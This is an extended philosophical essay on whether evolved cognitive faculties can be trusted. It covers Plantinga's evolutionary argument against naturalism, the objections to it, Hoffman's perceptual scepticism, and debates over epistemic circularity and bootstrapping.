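The philosopher Alvin Plantinga published an argument of this kind in 1991 and expanded it in a 1993 book. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he builds a later version from three propositions.

- *R*: our cognitive faculties, such as perception, memory and reason, are reliable, which means roughly that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true.
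- *N*: naturalism is true. Plantinga uses this word for the view that there is no God or anything like God, and he assumes that naturalists also take human beings to be wholly material.
- *E*: our faculties evolved in the way that current evolutionary theory describes.

Plantinga objects to the combination of *N* and *E*, but not to *E* by itself, because he thinks God could have guided evolution so that people came to know things. He first argues that P(*R* given *N* and *E*), the probability that our faculties are reliable if both are true, is either low or inscrutable (nobody can say what it is).

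His reason is that selection acts on what animals do, and on their beliefs only so far as those beliefs affect what they do. He quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that brains evolved to get an animal's body parts where they need to be, and that truth "definitely takes the hindmost". To avoid being swayed by our confidence in ourselves, he imagines creatures much like us on another planet and considers four ways their beliefs might relate to their behaviour.

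- Their beliefs don't cause their behaviour at all.
- Their beliefs cause behaviour, but not by virtue of their content, that is, of what the creatures believe. (In the same way, a folded letter can stop a table from wobbling whatever the letter says.) Plantinga calls this semantic epiphenomenalism.
- The content of their beliefs affects their behaviour, but the creatures would be better off without it.
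- The content of their beliefs affects their behaviour and helps them.

In the first two cases, selection can't favour true beliefs, because whether a belief is true depends on its content. Plantinga thinks the third case is too unlikely to matter. The fourth is the common-sense view, but even here he doubts that the beliefs would mostly be true, because behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs. His example is a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a tiger. Paul might run away because he knows it is dangerous. But he might also want to pet it and believe that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Or he might think the tiger is the starting signal for a race he wants to win. Each of these combinations would save his life.

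Plantinga then puts rough numbers on the possibilities. Let *C* be the case in which content affects behaviour helpfully. Leaving out the third possibility, the probability of *R* is an average over *C* and not-*C*, weighted by how likely each is given *N* and *E*:

P(*R*) = P(*R* given *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*R* given not-*C*) × P(not-*C*).

Every probability here also assumes *N* and *E*. Plantinga is willing to put P(*R* given *C*) at 0.9, and suggests 0.2 for P(*R* given not-*C*). He thinks it is very hard for a materialist to explain how the content of a belief could move a muscle, so he gives *C* a probability of only 0.3. This makes P(*R*) equal to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41.

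He says that other reasonable estimates would not change the result much. But he calculates in a note that the result is 0.55, more than a half, if *C* and not-*C* are equally likely, and 0.83 if someone is 90% confident that what people believe affects what they do. The estimate therefore depends more on the dispute about whether beliefs affect behavior than on biology.

Plantinga then argues that people who accept *N* and *E* and see that the probability is low or inscrutable have a defeater for *R*, a reason that removes their justification for believing it. He compares them to someone who buys a thermometer and then learns that the factory's owner hates technology and makes at least some of the instruments unreliable. The buyer can't say how likely it is that this one works and should stop trusting it, though it might still be right. Wollen gives the example of a clock that reads half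 past twelve. If a friend tells you that it stopped months ago, you lose your reason to think it is half past twelve, though it may be. Philosophers call this kind of defeater undercutting, whereas a rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false.

People who have a defeater for *R* have one for everything they believe, including *N* and *E*, since all their beliefs come from their faculties. Plantinga adds that they can't get rid of the defeater by finding evidence that their faculties work, because they would have to use those faculties to find it. He quotes the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who said it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him.

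### Kinds of self-defeat

Theories can defeat themselves in different ways. Some are false if anyone believes them. "Nobody has any beliefs" is true of a lifeless planet, but it becomes false as soon as someone there believes it. *N* and *E* could both be true even if people believed both, but if Plantinga is right, nobody who had understood his argument could rationally believe both.

In *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, Machuca uses the philosopher Richard Fumerton's distinction between formal and epistemic self-refutation. An argument is formally self-refuting if, for example, its conclusion contradicts its premises. It is epistemically self-refuting if the truth of its conclusion would leave people with no justification for accepting its premises. An argument from evolution to the conclusion that we have no reason to trust our faculties is epistemically self-refuting. It contains no contradiction,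 but anyone who accepts its conclusion loses their reasons for believing in evolution and for thinking the argument is valid.

This suggests a way out for the naturalist, which Plantinga considered in 1993. Someone who doubts all her faculties should also doubt the argument that led her to doubt them, because she used those faculties to follow it. The defeater then defeats itself, and she no longer has a reason to give up *N* and *E*. Plantinga replies that once she trusts her faculties and accepts *N* and *E* again, the argument gives her the same defeater, which again defeats itself. After a few rounds of this, he says, we may be excused for giving up and playing backgammon, as David Hume did to recover from his sceptical moods.

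The loop shows that a person can't comfortably accept *N* and *E* while thinking both that together they make *R* improbable or inscrutable and that this takes away all reason to believe *R*. It doesn't show which of these claims to reject. Plantinga rejects *N*, so he can make the argument without getting caught in the loop. Machuca describes a sceptic who also avoids it, because he accepts none of the claims and only wants to show other people what follows from their own beliefs. Naturalists who want to keep both *N* and *E* have to reject either the claim about probability or the inference from it to a defeater.

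### Whether evolved faculties are likely to be unreliable

Another of Plantinga's calculations makes the probability look tiny. He supposes that selection favours a brain state that is also a belief. If the belief's truth makes no difference to how useful the state is, he says, we should estimate the chance that it is true at about one half. For a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three quarters are true is then the same as the chance of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, which is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

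But beliefs aren't independent like coin tosses, because one faculty produces many of them. Suppose a thermometer is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. Each of its next 1,000 readings has a 50% chance of being right, and the chance that at least three quarters of them are right is also 50%. Or suppose a creature has ten independent faculties that each produce 100 beliefs, and each faculty is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. The chance that at least three quarters of all the beliefs are true is then about 5%. In a note, Plantinga puts this chance at no more than one in a million for a single faculty with 100 beliefs, but he gets that figure by treating those beliefs as independent too.

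Plantinga could give up the tiny probability and still argue that 5% or 50% is too low. His argument would then depend on the claim that each belief is as likely to be false as true, which in turn depends on how easily false beliefs can be useful. Paul's belief about petting saves him from one tiger. If he believes that running away is the way to pet anything he likes, he will also run away from his children. If he believes it only of tigers, he needs another lucky mistake for snakes, another for cliffs and another for deep water. He also has to tell his family where the tiger went. A true belief that tigers are dangerous would help him in all these situations and in new ones.

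Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, find serious errors in Plantinga's reasoning. They object, among other things, that he ignores which variants were available. Selection can only act on the types that a population contains. Even if some set of false beliefs would have helped Paul as much as true ones, we can't conclude that selection was as likely to produce them, since a brain that consistently produced those false beliefs might need a very unlikely series of mutations.

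Plantinga recognises that a single encounter with a tiger doesn't show that most of Paul's beliefs could be false. He therefore suggests that Paul might be systematically wrong. Perhaps Paul thinks that all plants and animals are witches, and can refer to them only as witches. He believes that this witch bears sweet fruit and that the striped witch eats people. If there are no witches, all these beliefs are false, but they would still guide him well.

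This example works better than the one about petting, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Paul is right about which plant has the fruit, what the fruit tastes like and which animal to avoid. These parts of his beliefs guide his behaviour, while the witchcraft doesn't affect it. Our ancestors may well have had many such additions to their beliefs, and selection would have done little to remove them. So the example gives us good reason to suspect beliefs that never affect whether an action succeeds, but little reason to think that Paul is wrong about where the tiger is.

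### Whether content depends on behaviour

Plantinga's examples also assume that we can decide what Paul believes separately from how he acts. The philosopher J. P. Moreland similarly suggested that creatures could survive well if large things looked small to them and small things looked large. Oppy replies that such creatures would make systematic errors about what to fight, flee from and eat, and would lose out to creatures that saw sizes correctly. Moreland could say that their behaviour might make up for the error, so that they fled from whatever looked tiny. But if they flee from large things, open their arms wide to carry them and never try to pick them up in one hand, it is hard to see why we should say those things look small to them.

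Many philosophers think that the content of a belief depends partly on what normally causes it and what it leads the believer to do. Evan Fales has argued that a brain state can represent heat only if heat causes it. On such a view, a creature's beliefs can't be unconnected to its surroundings, and semantic epiphenomenalism, in which the content of beliefs has no effect on behavior, could not occur on a large scale.

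Plantinga discusses a related objection to his claim that a brain state would have caused the same behaviour even if its content had been different. Some materialists answer that having a certain content is the same thing as having certain physical properties, so the content couldn't have been different while those properties stayed the same. He accepts that, if so, content does affect behaviour, but he thinks it still doesn't matter whether the content is true, because the same physical properties will cause the same movements either way. For example, a brain state during a dream may be useful whether or not the dream is true.

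A belief does cause the same movements whether it is true or false. A woman who believes there is water to the north will walk north whether or not she is right, but she will find water only if she is right. Selection acts on the results of behaviour, which depend on whether the belief is true as well as on the movements it causes. Dreams are an exception because sleepers hardly act on them.

Plantinga could reply that this assumes the woman's brain state is about water. If the state that sends her north were instead the belief that grass is blue, she would find water just as often and be wrong every time. That is possible only if content has no close connection with causes and behaviour, so the disagreement is about what gives a brain state its content. Plantinga thinks that Fred Dretske's account of how content could affect behaviour, one of the most promising, fails, partly because it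 can't distinguish logically equivalent beliefs, such as the belief that a shape has three straight sides and the belief that it has three corners. This may be a serious fault in a theory of content, but it gives us no reason to think that a creature's beliefs would be mostly false, because logically equivalent beliefs are always both true or both false.

### Whether a low probability takes away our reasons

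Even if Plantinga is right about the probability, Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, argues that a low or inscrutable conditional probability does not in general give us a defeater. For example, fewer than one person in a hundred has AB negative blood. A man who learns from a test that he has it doesn't have to give up this belief when he considers how rare it is, because the test is better evidence than the general statistic.

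We also seem to have plenty of evidence about our faculties besides *N* and *E*. People find their way home, catch balls and predict eclipses. Sight and touch usually agree about the shape of a cup. All we know about Plantinga's creatures on another planet is where their faculties came from, so it may be sensible to have no opinion about whether those faculties are reliable, but we know much more than that about ourselves.

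Plantinga answers that we relied on our faculties to gather this evidence. He says a cognitive check-up at a laboratory wouldn't help, because we would have to trust our eyes and memories about what the scientists told us. The blood test case is different because nobody had given the man a reason to distrust the test. And if people could always save a belief by counting it among their evidence, they would never have to give one up. The owner of the thermometer could argue that it reads 30 degrees, so it is 30 degrees outside, so the thermometer is accurate.

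This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to prove from scratch that our faculties work. However, naturalists aren't starting from scratch when they first consider the argument. They have to trust their faculties to learn about evolution and to judge what it makes probable. If they may use this part of biology, it is hard to see why they may not use the rest, including what biologists have found about how eyes guide movement. If they may use none of it, they can't conclude that the probability is low. The thermometer's owner learned about the factory without relying on the thermometer, but nobody can learn about all of their faculties without relying on any of them. So Plantinga needs to explain why we may rely on our faculties to raise the doubt but not to answer it.

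Fitelson and Sober add that theists have the same problem. If it is circular to rely on our faculties to argue that they are reliable, it is just as circular for a theist to rely on them to argue that an honest God designed them. Plantinga says that the theist doesn't need such an argument. On his view, God created people in his image, and so able to know things, which makes *R* likely, so the theist never gets the defeater.

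The two cases differ, but perhaps not by much. The bare claim that a powerful being made us doesn't make *R* likely, since that being might have had other plans. Plantinga gets a high probability by adding the traditional Christian belief that God wanted creatures who know things. A naturalist may ask why she can't also add some of her own beliefs about how brains work. William Ramsey has also pointed out that our faculties are somewhat unreliable, and that evolution seems to explain this better than theism does. If error management made people too quick to see danger, for example, we would expect that from selection, but it would be strange for a God who wanted us to know the truth to arrange it.

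Even if we had a defeater for *R*, it might not affect every belief. *R* is the claim that the great majority of our beliefs are true. A newspaper with several pages of horoscopes may get most things wrong, but that is no reason to doubt its football results if they have always been right. Selection probably made us better at some subjects than others, so we can't learn much about any one faculty from a single probability for all of them together.

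### The argument about metaphysics alone

So Plantinga and others have also offered narrower versions of the argument. Wollen mentions the philosophers Tyler McNabb and Thomas Crisp, who apply it only to abstract beliefs that had no effect on survival. Crisp argues that the ability to reason about such things stayed in the population because it helped people in the Pleistocene, when survival didn't depend on being right about naturalism or relativity. He concludes, in a doubt close to Darwin's, that naturalists can't say how likely this ability is to be reliable when people use it for metaphysics.

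Oppy discusses a version that Plantinga published in 2011, in which *R* says only that the faculties that produce our *metaphysical* beliefs are reliable. Oppy thinks this claim is obviously false, whatever we believe about God or evolution, because metaphysicians disagree about nearly everything. So theists have the same problem, which he thinks is mild. If someone gives each of 100 independent claims a 60% chance of being true, she should expect about 60 to be true and be almost sure that fewer than 75 are. She can know she isn't reliable in Plantinga's sense and still think each claim is more likely true than false.

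Oppy is right that people can have metaphysical opinions without being reliable about metaphysics, but the argument still has some force against anyone who is very confident of naturalism. He says a person may have good reasons to be very confident of a particular metaphysical belief, and naturalism might be one, but those who disagree with him think the same about their own beliefs.

The narrower argument is much weaker against *E*. Plantinga treats the combination of *N* and *E* as a metaphysical belief, but biologists believe in evolution because of fossils, anatomy and DNA, which they can check in ways that metaphysicians can't check their theories. Crisp would rightly say that people also need abstract reasoning to get from the fossils to the theory. But a person can doubt abstract reasoning without doubting all her faculties. She can still trust what she sees and remembers, so the loop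 doesn't start.

### Hoffman's use of evolution against perception

Critics make a similar charge against Donald Hoffman, who uses the theorem that fitness beats truth to argue that objects in space and time are like icons on a computer desktop. Biologists learned about natural selection by looking at finches, fossils and moths. If perception hides reality, as Hoffman says, it is unclear how we could learn from these observations how anything really came about. But without them, we have no reason to believe that natural selection shaped perception. Hoffman's argument would then be epistemically self-refuting, and it may be formally self-refuting as well. According to evolutionary theory, as biologists usually state it, organisms lived and died in space and time long before anyone could perceive them. If Hoffman starts from this theory and concludes that no such organisms exist apart from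 our perceptions, his conclusion contradicts his premises.

Hoffman has replied, for instance in his 2019 book *The Case Against Reality*, that the theorem is about perception and doesn't apply to mathematics or logic. He adds that selection might have favoured some basic ability in both, because two bites of an apple provide more food than one. He can therefore trust the reasoning that leads to the theorem. The philosopher J. N. Bagwell argued in 2023 that Hoffman's scepticism is self-defeating despite such replies.

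The reply seems to protect too little. A theorem about perception gives no reason to doubt logic, but this theorem shows only what happens if organisms of a certain kind compete for certain payoffs. To conclude anything about human perception, Hoffman also needs the claim that humans evolved in this way, and mathematicians can't prove that. Similarly, someone can prove that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees without knowing whether a particular field is a triangle.

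His apple example also raises a problem for his view. An animal that can't tell one bite from two gains nothing from being able to add, so selection could favour arithmetic in this way only if perception gave the animal fairly accurate information about quantities. If such selection is enough to make arithmetic trustworthy, it should make some of our perceptions trustworthy too. If it isn't, because more food isn't always better and selection rewards only fitness, then arithmetic needs some other support. Either way, selection gives Hoffman no good reason to trust mathematics while doubting all of perception.

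Hoffman also replies that his argument doesn't need DNA, animals or anything else in space and time. It needs only the abstract pattern of variation, selection and inheritance, which could hold in a reality very different from the one we perceive. This would remove the contradiction between his premises and his conclusion. But our evidence that this pattern produced our minds still comes from what we perceive, such as finches and fossils. Hoffman might say that icons can be informative without resembling what they represent, as a file's icon shows whether the file has been deleted. That would let him use the evidence, but he would have to admit that perception reveals something about how reality is organised, and it would then be much less clear what perception hides.

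He could also follow Plantinga's example and assume the usual evolutionary theory only to show that it leads to trouble. This would answer the charge that he relies on a theory he is trying to refute. But he would then have shown at most that something in the usual picture is wrong, and the mistake might be his own assumption that payoffs need not follow the structure of the world. He would also have to stop using natural selection to explain why we perceive icons instead of reality, since he would no longer be claiming that natural selection took place.

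## Whether evolved reasoning can vouch for itself

Some people who reject arguments like Plantinga's go further and claim that evolution gives us reason to trust our faculties. They argue that our ancestors could hardly have survived with very poor eyesight and memory, so ours are probably good. Machuca sets out a general version of this argument, which he calls vindicating.

1. Natural selection shaped the ways in which we form beliefs.
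2. Selection favours only what helps organisms to survive and reproduce.
3. Forming beliefs that mostly track the truth helps organisms to survive and reproduce more than forming beliefs that don't.
4. So we are justified in believing that our ways of forming beliefs are reliable.

The third premise is more plausible for some subjects than for others, but suppose for now that it is true of all of them. Biologists relied on their eyes, memories and reasoning to discover natural selection, so if those faculties were unreliable, we would have no reason to accept the first premise. Vlerick and Broadbent make this complaint about a similar argument for trusting science. Nobody reasonable would accept its starting point without already trusting science, so the argument gives nobody a new reason to trust science.

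### Two ways of arguing in a circle

An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises. "Smith is honest and his shop is cheap, so Smith is honest" is valid, because its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but it is useless to anyone wondering whether Smith is honest. The vindicating argument isn't logically circular, since none of its three premises is that our faculties are reliable.

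The philosopher William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined a less obvious kind of circular argument. Suppose a woman keeps a record of her beliefs to show that her senses are reliable. At nine o'clock she believed there was a cup on the table, and there was. At ten she believed it was raining, and it was. After a few hundred entries, she concludes that her senses are reliable. That conclusion isn't among her premises, but she knows there was a cup on the table only because she looked. She has relied on her senses to argue that they are reliable. Philosophers call this epistemic circularity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the same problem arises for memory, introspection and reasoning, because we can't show that any of these is reliable without relying on it at some point.

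A person can rely on a faculty for the premises of an argument or for the step from the premises to the conclusion. In the woman's record, her senses supply the premises. Someone who argues that induction (inferring what will happen from what has happened) will keep working because it has worked so far relies on induction for the step. The vindicating argument relies on our faculties for both the premises and the step.

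Alston did not think this made such arguments worthless. He held that if something looks like a cup to a person, and they have no special reason for doubt, they are justified in believing it is a cup. They don't first need a justified belief that their eyes are reliable. If they did, they would need another source of belief to support that one, then another to support the next, and so on. Since we have to stop somewhere, Alston asked why we shouldn't stop at the beginning. On this view, the woman is justified in believing her premises, and they support her conclusion.

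But Alston admitted that this is less than people hope for. It shows only that *if* our senses are reliable, a record like the woman's can justify us in believing that they are. Someone who asks whether to trust a source wants to know whether it is actually reliable, and Alston said that giving them a conditional answer is like offering "a stone instead of bread".

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

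In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that the worry about circularity came from an ambition we should give up. Earlier philosophers had hoped to derive science from something more certain, such as each person's sensory experience. That derivation can't use psychology or biology, because they are among the sciences it is meant to support. But the aim is hopeless, since even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed.

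In 1928, the German philosopher Rudolf Carnap attempted something less ambitious: translating statements about physical objects into statements about experience, using only logic and set theory. As *Quine's Argument from Despair* explains, this failed when Carnap tried to assign the colours in a person's visual field to points in physical space. To tell whether she saw something red or only hallucinated it, a person has to consider how that experience fits with her others, including later ones. So a statement about one red spot has no fixed translation.

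Quine concluded that we should "settle for psychology" and study how people actually get from the stimulation of their senses to a theory of the world. The psychologists who study this also have only their senses to rely on. Quine did not mind, because he wanted to understand science and did not expect this understanding to be more secure than science itself.

He took his image for this from *Protocol Sentences* (1932) by the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath. *Protocol Sentences* compares us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock and start again with the best materials. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on others while they do it. Neurath was arguing against Carnap's view that reports of observations need no checking. He imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand, Kalon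 writes that he sees nothing in the room but a table. With his right, he writes that at the same moment he sees nothing but a bird. At least one of these reports has to be rejected, so even reports of observations need checking.

In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that our inborn sense of which things are alike is presumably a product of natural selection, so far as it helps us predict what will happen. But he denied that this justified induction, and Machuca notes that he called such a justification circular because biology itself depends on induction. Quine took it for granted that induction works and used Darwin's theory to help explain why. This explanation avoids the fault in the vindicating argument, since we can explain why a bridge stays up without first proving that it does.

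People who already trust science are therefore entitled to use biology to study their own minds. But Quine does not tell them how much to trust what they find. *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized* describes Jaegwon Kim's 1988 objection that psychology can show how people form beliefs but not whether they should. If a psychologist reports that most people trust their eyes and that fortune-tellers trust their crystal balls, we still need a way to tell who is being sensible.

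Quine challenged sceptics but did not refute them. He pointed out that they get their doubts from science. They say that our senses may deceive us because a straight stick looks bent in water, but we call this an illusion only because we believe the stick is really straight. *Quine's Argument from Despair* therefore interprets him as rejecting any standpoint outside science, for sceptics as well as for their opponents. Still, Quine allowed that a sceptic may assume science in order to refute it. The philosopher Barry Stroud added that if our theories go beyond what our senses receive, as Quine thought, the world might be quite different from what those theories describe. Quine could answer that we know about our senses only from science. That is true, but a sceptic who assumes science for the sake of argument has already granted it.

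### When knowledge comes too easily

If we may use a source of belief to assess itself, a good result can seem far too easy to get. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated this in 2000 with a driver called Roxanne, whose case Barnett retells. Her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so and no other information about the fuel level. When she sees that the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She combines these two beliefs and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After a month, she has a long list of successes and no failures, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

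Roxanne has obviously not found out whether her gauge works, since her list would be just as perfect if the needle had been stuck on "full" all month. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping. It is a problem for reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can give people knowledge even if they don't know it is reliable. On this view, Roxanne learns how much fuel she has each time she looks at the gauge. She also knows what the gauge reads, and it is hard to see what is wrong with combining these two facts, or with generalising from many cases. Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, credits the argument to Vogel and Stewart Cohen, and finds recent attempts to accept its conclusion unconvincing.

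Cohen gives a quicker example. A man sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. If it is red, then it isn't a white table under a red light. So he seems able to rule out a white table under a red light just by looking, though such a table would have looked the same to him.

*Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge* explains that the problem also affects views on which perceptual experience can give people knowledge whether or not they are in a position to know that it is reliable. Alston's position is close to this, and the woman with the cup is in much the same situation as Roxanne. Cohen discusses a principle that would avoid the problem, on which a source can give a person knowledge only if they already know that it is reliable. But then Roxanne would have to check the gauge with a dipstick. To do that, she would need to know that her eyes were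 reliable, which she could learn only by using some other source. According to Machuca, the philosopher James Van Cleve thinks that easy knowledge and scepticism may be the only options.

### Whether we would have noticed

Roxanne's mistake suggests a way to tell good circular arguments from bad ones. Vlerick and Broadbent take this test from the philosopher of science Peter Lipton, who asked whether "if the conclusion had not been true, you would have noticed". Lipton called an assessment of a method self-certifying if using the method guarantees that it will pass.

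Their example, like one of Plantinga's, is a thermometer. If its owner checks it only against its own readings, it will pass every time, even if it always reads ten degrees too high. But if she compares it with several independent thermometers, a fault will probably show up as a disagreement.

We can use Bayes' rule to see how much each check is worth. Suppose that she begins by thinking the thermometer is equally likely to be accurate or faulty. Suppose also that an accurate thermometer would agree with the others 95% of the time and a faulty one only 10% of the time. If hers agrees, her confidence that it is accurate should rise from 50% to

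0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = about 90%.

If she checks the thermometer against itself, it is certain to pass whether or not it is accurate, and the same calculation gives

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 50%.

She has learned nothing. Roxanne's confidence in her gauge should stay where it was for the same reason.

The test also works for human faculties. A man who wants to know how well he remembers appointments could write each one in a diary, wait a month, list the ones he remembers and compare the list with the diary. He still relies on his memory to know what the words mean and which diary is his, but if he were bad at remembering appointments, he would find gaps in the list. If he only tried to recall how often he had forgotten an appointment, he may remember hardly any cases, because a bad memory would have lost many of them too.

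Assessments of the first kind often turn out badly. Vlerick and Broadbent mention the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on errors of judgement, in which people used human reasoning to discover that human reasoning is worse in some ways than they had assumed. Vlerick and Broadbent call this approach Humean Bootstrapping, after Hume's point that we can't help using certain methods. The name is unfortunate, because they recommend exactly what Roxanne failed to do.

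The test can't show that all our faculties taken together are reliable. If all the thermometers came from a factory that printed the scale two degrees too high, they would agree with one another and all be wrong. Our senses and our powers of reasoning share an evolutionary history, so they may share faults as well. We can discover that one faculty is unreliable if others don't fail in a matching way, but if all our faculties failed in ways that hid one another's mistakes, we wouldn't notice. Vlerick and Broadbent accept this limit and recommend testing one faculty at a time in one domain at a time.

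Critics call the general argument from evolution self-certifying, which is a little harsh. Biologists could have found that selection usually favours inaccurate perception, so the result wasn't guaranteed. Donald Hoffman thinks they should have found this. But the argument is a poor test of our reasoning, because if our reasoning were bad enough, we might do the biology badly too and never find out.

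Lipton's test therefore gives someone who trusts science a reason, which Quine did not provide, to trust some faculties more and others less. Similarly, a person who doubts only their memory can learn a lot from a diary. But as Vlerick and Broadbent acknowledge, the test cannot help someone who doubts all their faculties at once.

### Examining a brain with that brain

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a similar attitude in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question about how well his brain works and on which problems. Its evolutionary history gives him specific reasons for doubt, since it evolved on the savanna, not for doing mathematics, but the same history explains how it could work at all. He weighs these points with his brain because he has nothing else to use. Even trusting a computer program instead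 would be his own decision.

Yudkowsky knows that evidence alone doesn't tell anyone what to expect. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn without putting any back, and gets three red and six white. If they began by thinking that every proportion of red balls was equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If they began by thinking that the urn held ten red balls and ten white ones, the same draws make the chance 7/11, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red.

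He then imagines creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing. If we ask why they go on reasoning this way, they reply that it has never worked for them before. By their standards this is an excellent reason, so even a terrible way of thinking can be used to justify itself.

Yudkowsky answers that most possible minds with consistent views about themselves would be wrong, but that ours is not a random one. Natural selection would soon have removed creatures who drew backwards lessons from experience. This plausibly explains why we aren't like them, but we have to use our usual reasoning to accept it, and he admits that he is reasoning in a loop.

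Yudkowsky thinks such a loop differs from ordinary circular reasoning, and illustrates the difference with a sheet of paper that has two sentences on it. One says that everything on the sheet is true, and the other says that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing about helium caused anyone to write that number, so it would be a miracle if it were right. By contrast, we can explain how light from a cup affects a person's eyes and how selection favoured eyes that respond to light. Yudkowsky gives no exact rule for separating the two cases and says common sense should be able to do it. Lipton's test largely separates them, since the sheet would read the same whatever the mass of a helium atom.

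The main lesson for people who trust science is that they have to keep checking, because Yudkowsky lets them use their present principles to examine those same principles but not to declare any of them beyond question. He offers less to a sceptic. He says that he isn't trying to win arguments with an ideal philosopher who begins with an empty mind, and that no argument can be explained to a rock. But a sceptic, unlike a rock, can follow an argument. So can his backwards creatures, who would draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, and he has no argument that would persuade them by their own standards.

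### Animal and reflective knowledge

The philosopher Ernest Sosa tries to explain how knowledge can get started without such self-examination. In his terms, a creature has animal knowledge if it is right because it has used a reliable ability, even if it has no opinion about that ability. A bird that hears a cat can know a cat is there without knowing anything about ears. A person has reflective knowledge if they also understand, at least in outline, how they came to know something and why that way of knowing can be trusted.

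Sosa uses this distinction to answer the problem of easy knowledge. On his account, people first build a large stock of animal knowledge by using their senses. They then use it to form a view of what their senses are and how well these work, and this view supports the beliefs they started with. In his 2009 book *Reflective Knowledge*, he argues that this circle is virtuous, because the parts of a person's knowledge support one another better as it grows.

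Sosa's reflective knowledge is one kind of reflexive knowledge because it is partly about the knower's own abilities. Animal knowledge need not be reflexive. But a person could have reflective knowledge without knowing about natural selection. For example, an optician in 1800 could have explained quite well why people should trust their eyes at ten feet but not at a mile.

An obvious objection is that a fortune-teller could do the same. She forms many beliefs about distant events by gazing into her crystal ball, then uses the ball to check whether crystal balls are reliable. If the answer is always yes, her beliefs may support one another as well as ours do. Sosa can reply that crystal balls aren't reliable, so she never had any animal knowledge to build on. This is a real difference between her and us, but she would say that our eyes aren't reliable either. Battaly (2012), in *Sosa's reflective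 knowledge*, discusses his reply to this objection and concludes that the circularity is damaging after all, although she doesn't think it prevents our perceptual beliefs from being justified.

The ball's predictions would do badly if the fortune-teller compared them with what happened, whereas people who check their eyes with a ruler or their hands usually find that the results agree. So someone who trusts science can explain why they are better off than she is. But a sceptic learns only that we know a great deal if our faculties are in fact reliable, which is the kind of answer Alston called a stone instead of bread.

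### Reasoning on its own terms

In *The Last Word* (1997), Thomas Nagel argued that reasoning is a special case among our faculties. He was responding to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who had suggested in 1993 that some principles seem self-evident to us because natural selection favoured people to whom they seemed so. Nagel replied that we can't base our trust in reason on this explanation, since we have to use reason to assess it. He thought the explanation should worry us more than it reassures us unless we have some independent basis for trusting reason.

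Suppose a woman knows that all her keys are in her bag and that the shed key is one of her keys. She is entitled to conclude that the shed key is in her bag because this follows from what she knows. If a biologist told her that her ancestors had benefited from making such inferences, her reasons would be no better than before. She would also have to make similar inferences to follow what the biologist said. Nagel holds that we must be able to see that an argument is good by thinking about the argument itself before we can reasonably believe that natural selection helped produce creatures who can see such things.

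This seems right about basic logic. A person can stop trusting their eyes and feel their way around, but nobody can put logic aside while working out whether to trust it. The argument is weaker for other faculties, such as memory. Nothing in the content of a memory shows that it is accurate, and we learn when to trust our memories partly by studying how memory works.

Nagel also cannot mean that every inference that feels compelling is sound. After a fair coin has landed heads five times, many people wrongly feel sure that tails is now more likely. He would say that we discover this mistake by reasoning better, and he would be right, because we correct it by thinking again about what makes a coin land as it does. But people who trust reason on its own terms still have to check particular inferences.

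Nagel argues that people who trust science shouldn't look to evolution for a guarantee of logic, because they would already have to trust logic to accept the guarantee. He also has a strong reply to sceptics who give reasons for doubting reason, which is that they rely on reason in doing so. The same applies to someone who suggests that logic may just be the way human beings happen to think, if they expect us to draw a conclusion from that. This reply doesn't prove that reason is reliable, and it has no effect on a sceptic who offers no arguments.

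### Suspending judgment

Machuca's sceptic, who argues only from other people's beliefs, is of roughly this kind. Machuca models him on the Pyrrhonists of ancient Greece, who suspended judgment and reported only how things appeared to them. This sceptic finds that anyone who believes in evolution faces a dilemma. If they think false beliefs can be as useful as true ones, they have a reason to distrust the faculties that led them to believe in evolution. If they think true beliefs are more useful, they can defend their faculties only by arguing in a circle. Both options seem unacceptable, so the sceptic suggests that believers in evolution suspend judgment about whether their faculties are reliable.

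Machuca suspects that philosophers accept some circular arguments only because they want to avoid scepticism. He quotes Andrew Moon, who defends such arguments but admits he is uncomfortable using his memory to believe that his memory is reliable. Machuca also discusses an example from Michael Bergmann, in which Tom has come to doubt his senses, so a circular argument can't help him. Becky has never doubted hers and is only curious about why she trusts them, so Bergmann thinks the circularity isn't a problem for her. Machuca answers that the important question is whether Becky *should* have doubts. If scepticism is so implausible that she shouldn't, then Tom shouldn't either. If Tom's doubts are reasonable, Becky has been lucky not to think of them.

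This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks circular arguments are acceptable just because nobody has raised a doubt. But Machuca's dilemma doesn't cover every case. A person can believe that true beliefs are usually more useful, and use this only to explain why their faculties work, as Quine did with induction, rather than as a reason to trust them. They then have no circular argument to give up. They may also think truth is useful in some areas and not in others, in which case they have no reason to give a single verdict on all their faculties.

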